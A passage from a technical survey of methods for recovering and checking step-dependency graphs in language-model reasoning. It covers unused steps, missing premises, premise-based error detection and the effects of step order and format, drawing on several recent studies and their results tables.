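The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaves steps unused in two thirds of its correct solutions, even though the prompt told the models to cite every step later on. But Flash writes nearly twice as many steps as GPT-4.1, so it has more steps that could go unused. When Flash was allowed to think before answering, the share of its solutions that were both correct and free of unused steps rose to 35.9%, still well below its accuracy of 64.0%.

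Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models search among possible approaches instead of reasoning rigorously. This is a strong conclusion to draw from unused steps, since a person may also work out a quantity and then find that it isn't needed. The measure also assumes that every step is correct, on the grounds that other tools can check this, so a solution with a false inference can count as perfect reasoning.

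Some steps also look unused when they are not. In one of Flash's solutions to a geometry problem, 8 of the 33 steps have no later step that cites them:

- Four add commentary that the solution doesn't need.
- Two belong to a method that the model dropped halfway through.
- Two state the order of points along a line, which later steps rely on when they add up lengths.

In the last case, the later steps lack a premise because the model used the order of the points without citing it. A program that reads only the citations can't distinguish this case from a detour.

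Such graphs also can't reveal every circular argument. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), a framework for measuring chains of thought, assumes that the graph has no cycles because a model can use only text that it has already written. Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption. EntailmentWriter's tree about compression waves is circular, but its graph would contain no cycle if the two statements of the hypothesis were separate nodes.

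### Claims and missing premises in puzzle solutions

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) recovered graphs from reasoning that models had written freely. They used logic puzzles because a program can check many of the claims a model makes along the way. Across 21 kinds of puzzle, GPT-5 solved 54% of instances, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 each solved 44%, and Qwen3 235B solved 34%. None solved more than 6% at the hardest level.

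GPT-5's reasoning isn't public, so the graphs come only from the other three models, and only from a puzzle called Tents, in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid. The extraction has three stages:

1. **Claims.** Pattern matching and GPT-5.2 pick out individual claims from the text, such as "there is a tent in row 2, column 3". GPT-5.2 then removes any that the text doesn't support.
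2. **Links.** GPT-5-mini takes one claim at a time and reads the text before it. It either names a rule and the earlier claims from which the new claim follows, or treats the claim as given.
3. **Verification.** A program checks the claims against the puzzle and its solution. It skips claims about a half-finished grid, which make up less than 15% of the total.

If an inference depends on something that isn't among the extracted claims, GPT-5-mini adds a placeholder. Suppose a model writes that only one cell in row 2 is free and concludes that a tent goes there. The conclusion also requires the row to need another tent:

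```
C4         Only column 3 is free in row 2
C_MISSING  (row 2 still needs a tent)
    -> C5  There is a tent in row 2, column 3
```

A placeholder corresponds to a missing premise in an entailment tree, but it is weak evidence that the model left something out. The first stage may have overlooked a claim that the model did state. The instructions also encourage GPT-5-mini to add a placeholder when this lets it explain a claim it would otherwise treat as given. Berdoz and colleagues use placeholders to complete the graphs and don't count them separately in their measures of reasoning, so their results can't be used to compare how often the models leave out premises.

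The study does compare how widely the models spread their reasoning. Imagine starting at a random claim that depends on nothing and following random links until there are none left. If $H$ is the entropy of the visits to the different claims, $|V|$ the number of claims in the graph and $|C^*|$ the number needed to state the solution, the efficiency is

$$\eta = \frac{\log |V| - H}{\log |V| - \log |C^*|}.$$

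Efficiency is 0 if the visits are spread evenly over all the claims, and 1 if they are as concentrated as an even spread over $|C^*|$ claims. Berdoz and colleagues tried six models as extractors, and DeepSeek's reasoning had the lowest efficiency with each of them, though with GPT-5.2 the difference was tiny (0.14 against 0.15 for the other two).

For all three models, larger graphs contained a smaller share of correct claims. The correlation was −0.90 for DeepSeek, −0.71 for Qwen and −0.53 for Kimi. Harder puzzles probably explain much of this, since they require more claims and cause more mistakes.

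A comparison of 35 correct solutions with 10 failed ones of matching sizes suggests that failures begin early. In the failed solutions, 78% of claims were correct, compared with 90% in the correct ones, and the first mistake came about half as deep in the graph. Even in the correct solutions, only 43% of claims helped establish the answer.

The claims in these graphs are more reliable than the links. Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 links by hand, counting each inference with all its premises as one link, and found 75.5% fully correct. Most of the rest were missing a premise. If such errors were independent, a chain of three inferences would be fully correct only 43% of the time, even if the model's own reasoning had no gaps. Repeated extractions from the same text also produced somewhat different sets of claims, whose average overlap ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 depending on which model wrote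 the text.

A recovered graph describes only what the model wrote. It can help a reader check an argument even if it is not faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, that is, even if it does not accurately represent how the model reached its answer.

### Checking a step against its own premises

The verifier in NLProofS receives only the premises that a step cites. Ordinary prose doesn't list each step's premises, so *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to find them first. The paper defines the premises of a step $s_i$ in a mathematical solution as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but should no longer be enough if any one of them is removed.

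Once the model has linked the steps, it checks each one for miscalculations by reading it on its own, and for faulty logic by reading it with its premises. A program then follows the links to find accumulation errors, which are steps that are sound in themselves but depend on a wrong one. For example, if a solution gives 26 as the number of pens in four boxes of six, and then adds 10 pens to get 36, the addition is right but uses the wrong number from the earlier step.

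The baseline method gives the model the question and all the earlier steps, and asks it to classify the new step directly. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results for MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Checking model | Wrong solutions, all earlier text (%) | Wrong solutions, own premises (%) | Right solutions, all earlier text (%) | Right solutions, own premises (%) |
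|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 52.2 | 90.6 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 | 70.9 | 96.2 | 77.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 53.2 | 69.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50.9 | 70.1 | 98.6 | 91.8 |

The percentages are the share of steps that the model classified correctly. Checking a step against its own premises finds more errors, but the model also rejects more sound steps. GPT-4o's accuracy rises by 19 points on wrong solutions and falls by 7 on right ones. The method is harmful overall for the smallest model, which misclassifies almost half of the steps in correct solutions when using it.

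Much of the improvement comes from tracing inherited errors. Mukherjee and colleagues break down the wrong solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, by type of step:

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier text (%) | Llama 3.1 70B, own premises (%) | GPT-4o, all earlier text (%) | GPT-4o, own premises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| New error | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
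| Inherited error | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

The gain is 7 to 14 points for new errors and 32 to 46 points for inherited ones. But for inherited errors, a program does the classifying once the model has found the original mistake, while the baseline model has to recognise the inheritance itself. The two methods also use different prompts, so even the smaller gain may not come entirely from hiding the rest of the text.

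Some of the false alarms probably come from missing links, because a sound step seems unsupported when the model overlooks one of its premises. Llama 3.1 8B found 82% of the premises in MATH solutions, GPT-4o found 90% and Llama 3.1 70B found 97%. About 30% of the two larger models' links were to steps that weren't needed, but an extra premise does less damage than a missing one because the checker can still verify the step. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o mostly did about as well with their own links as with the reference links, so faulty links seem to be a minor problem for capable models.

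The reference links and error labels came from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers inspected 71 examples and disagreed with the premises in four and the error labels in five. These rates are low, but the sample is small.

Mukherjee and colleagues also had GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct solutions, and these were easier to find than Llama's own mistakes. On GSM8K, GPT-4o classified 87% of the steps correctly in the altered solutions, compared with 65% in the solutions Llama got wrong itself. The verifier in NLProofS was trained on valid steps that a program had altered, so a similar gap could limit how well it detects a prover's real mistakes.

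### Changing the order or the format

No published experiment seems to have had a general-purpose model write the same reasoning graph in different orders and then checked whether each step was valid. The closest test used small models trained for the purpose. In *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, An, Imani and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 propositional logic proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. One copy of the model learned from the proofs in their normal order, and another learned from them with the steps reversed.

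The model trained on the normal order did better on 1,000 new theorems. An and colleagues report a difference of 11 percent in proof success, and 20 percent on a measure based only on whether the proof commands work, not on the statements between them. Both measures apply to whole proofs, so they don't show how many individual steps were valid.

The result supports writing each step after the ones it depends on, but it doesn't show that a tree should run from leaves to root. In these Lean proofs, the statements between commands describe what remains to be proved, so the normal order works back from the goal, while EntailmentBank's strings start from the facts.

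The effect was much larger in a second task, where An and colleagues trained models to multiply two four-digit numbers and prove the result. Models that had to write the answer before the proof got no answers right. They were also slow to learn the simplest part of the proof, which splits a number into thousands, hundreds, tens and ones. This part depends only on the question, but it comes last in the reversed text. An and colleagues think the models first learned to connect it with everything written before it. EntailmentWriter may have learned similar false connections to the hypothesis and to uncited facts.

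Zhang and colleagues tested format more directly by having GPT-4.1 solve the AIME problems both in ordinary prose and in their graph format. Accuracy hardly changed (25.7% in prose and 26.5% as a graph), but the graph solutions were less than half as long and more often closed. The size of the difference depends on which model identified the links:

| Model that identified the links | Correct and closed, prose (%) | Correct and closed, graph format (%) |
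|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 7.8 | 14.7 |
| o4-mini | 4.7 | 11.4 |

The graph prompt adds about six or seven points in each row, but the gain may come from its examples and instructions rather than the format. It included four worked examples and told the model to leave out irrelevant steps, while the prose prompt had no examples and asked only for a step-by-step solution. Changing the graph prompt's layout from bullet points to a table made almost no difference (16.8% and 16.5%).

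The extractor matters about as much as the format. The prose solutions are the same in all three rows, but their score more than halves when o4-mini identifies the links instead of GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues read ten solutions that GPT-4.1 had judged closed and another model had not. They found that GPT-4.1's links were better, so the fault in those cases was in the graph the other model recovered.

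The direction of reasoning may also matter, regardless of the order in which the steps are written. *LogicTree* reports that language models draw individual inferences more accurately when they reason forwards from facts than backwards from a goal.

Having a model write one step at a time and name the premises also doesn't stop a known answer from shaping the reasoning. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes a prompt for writing a graph one node at a time, with the direct prerequisites of each node named. Before the final step, the prompt gives the model the answer that most of its earlier attempts reached. One version lets the model choose the other answer if the steps support it. Another calls for reasoning that "rigorously leads to this conclusion", so the model has to justify the majority answer even if the earlier steps support the other one.
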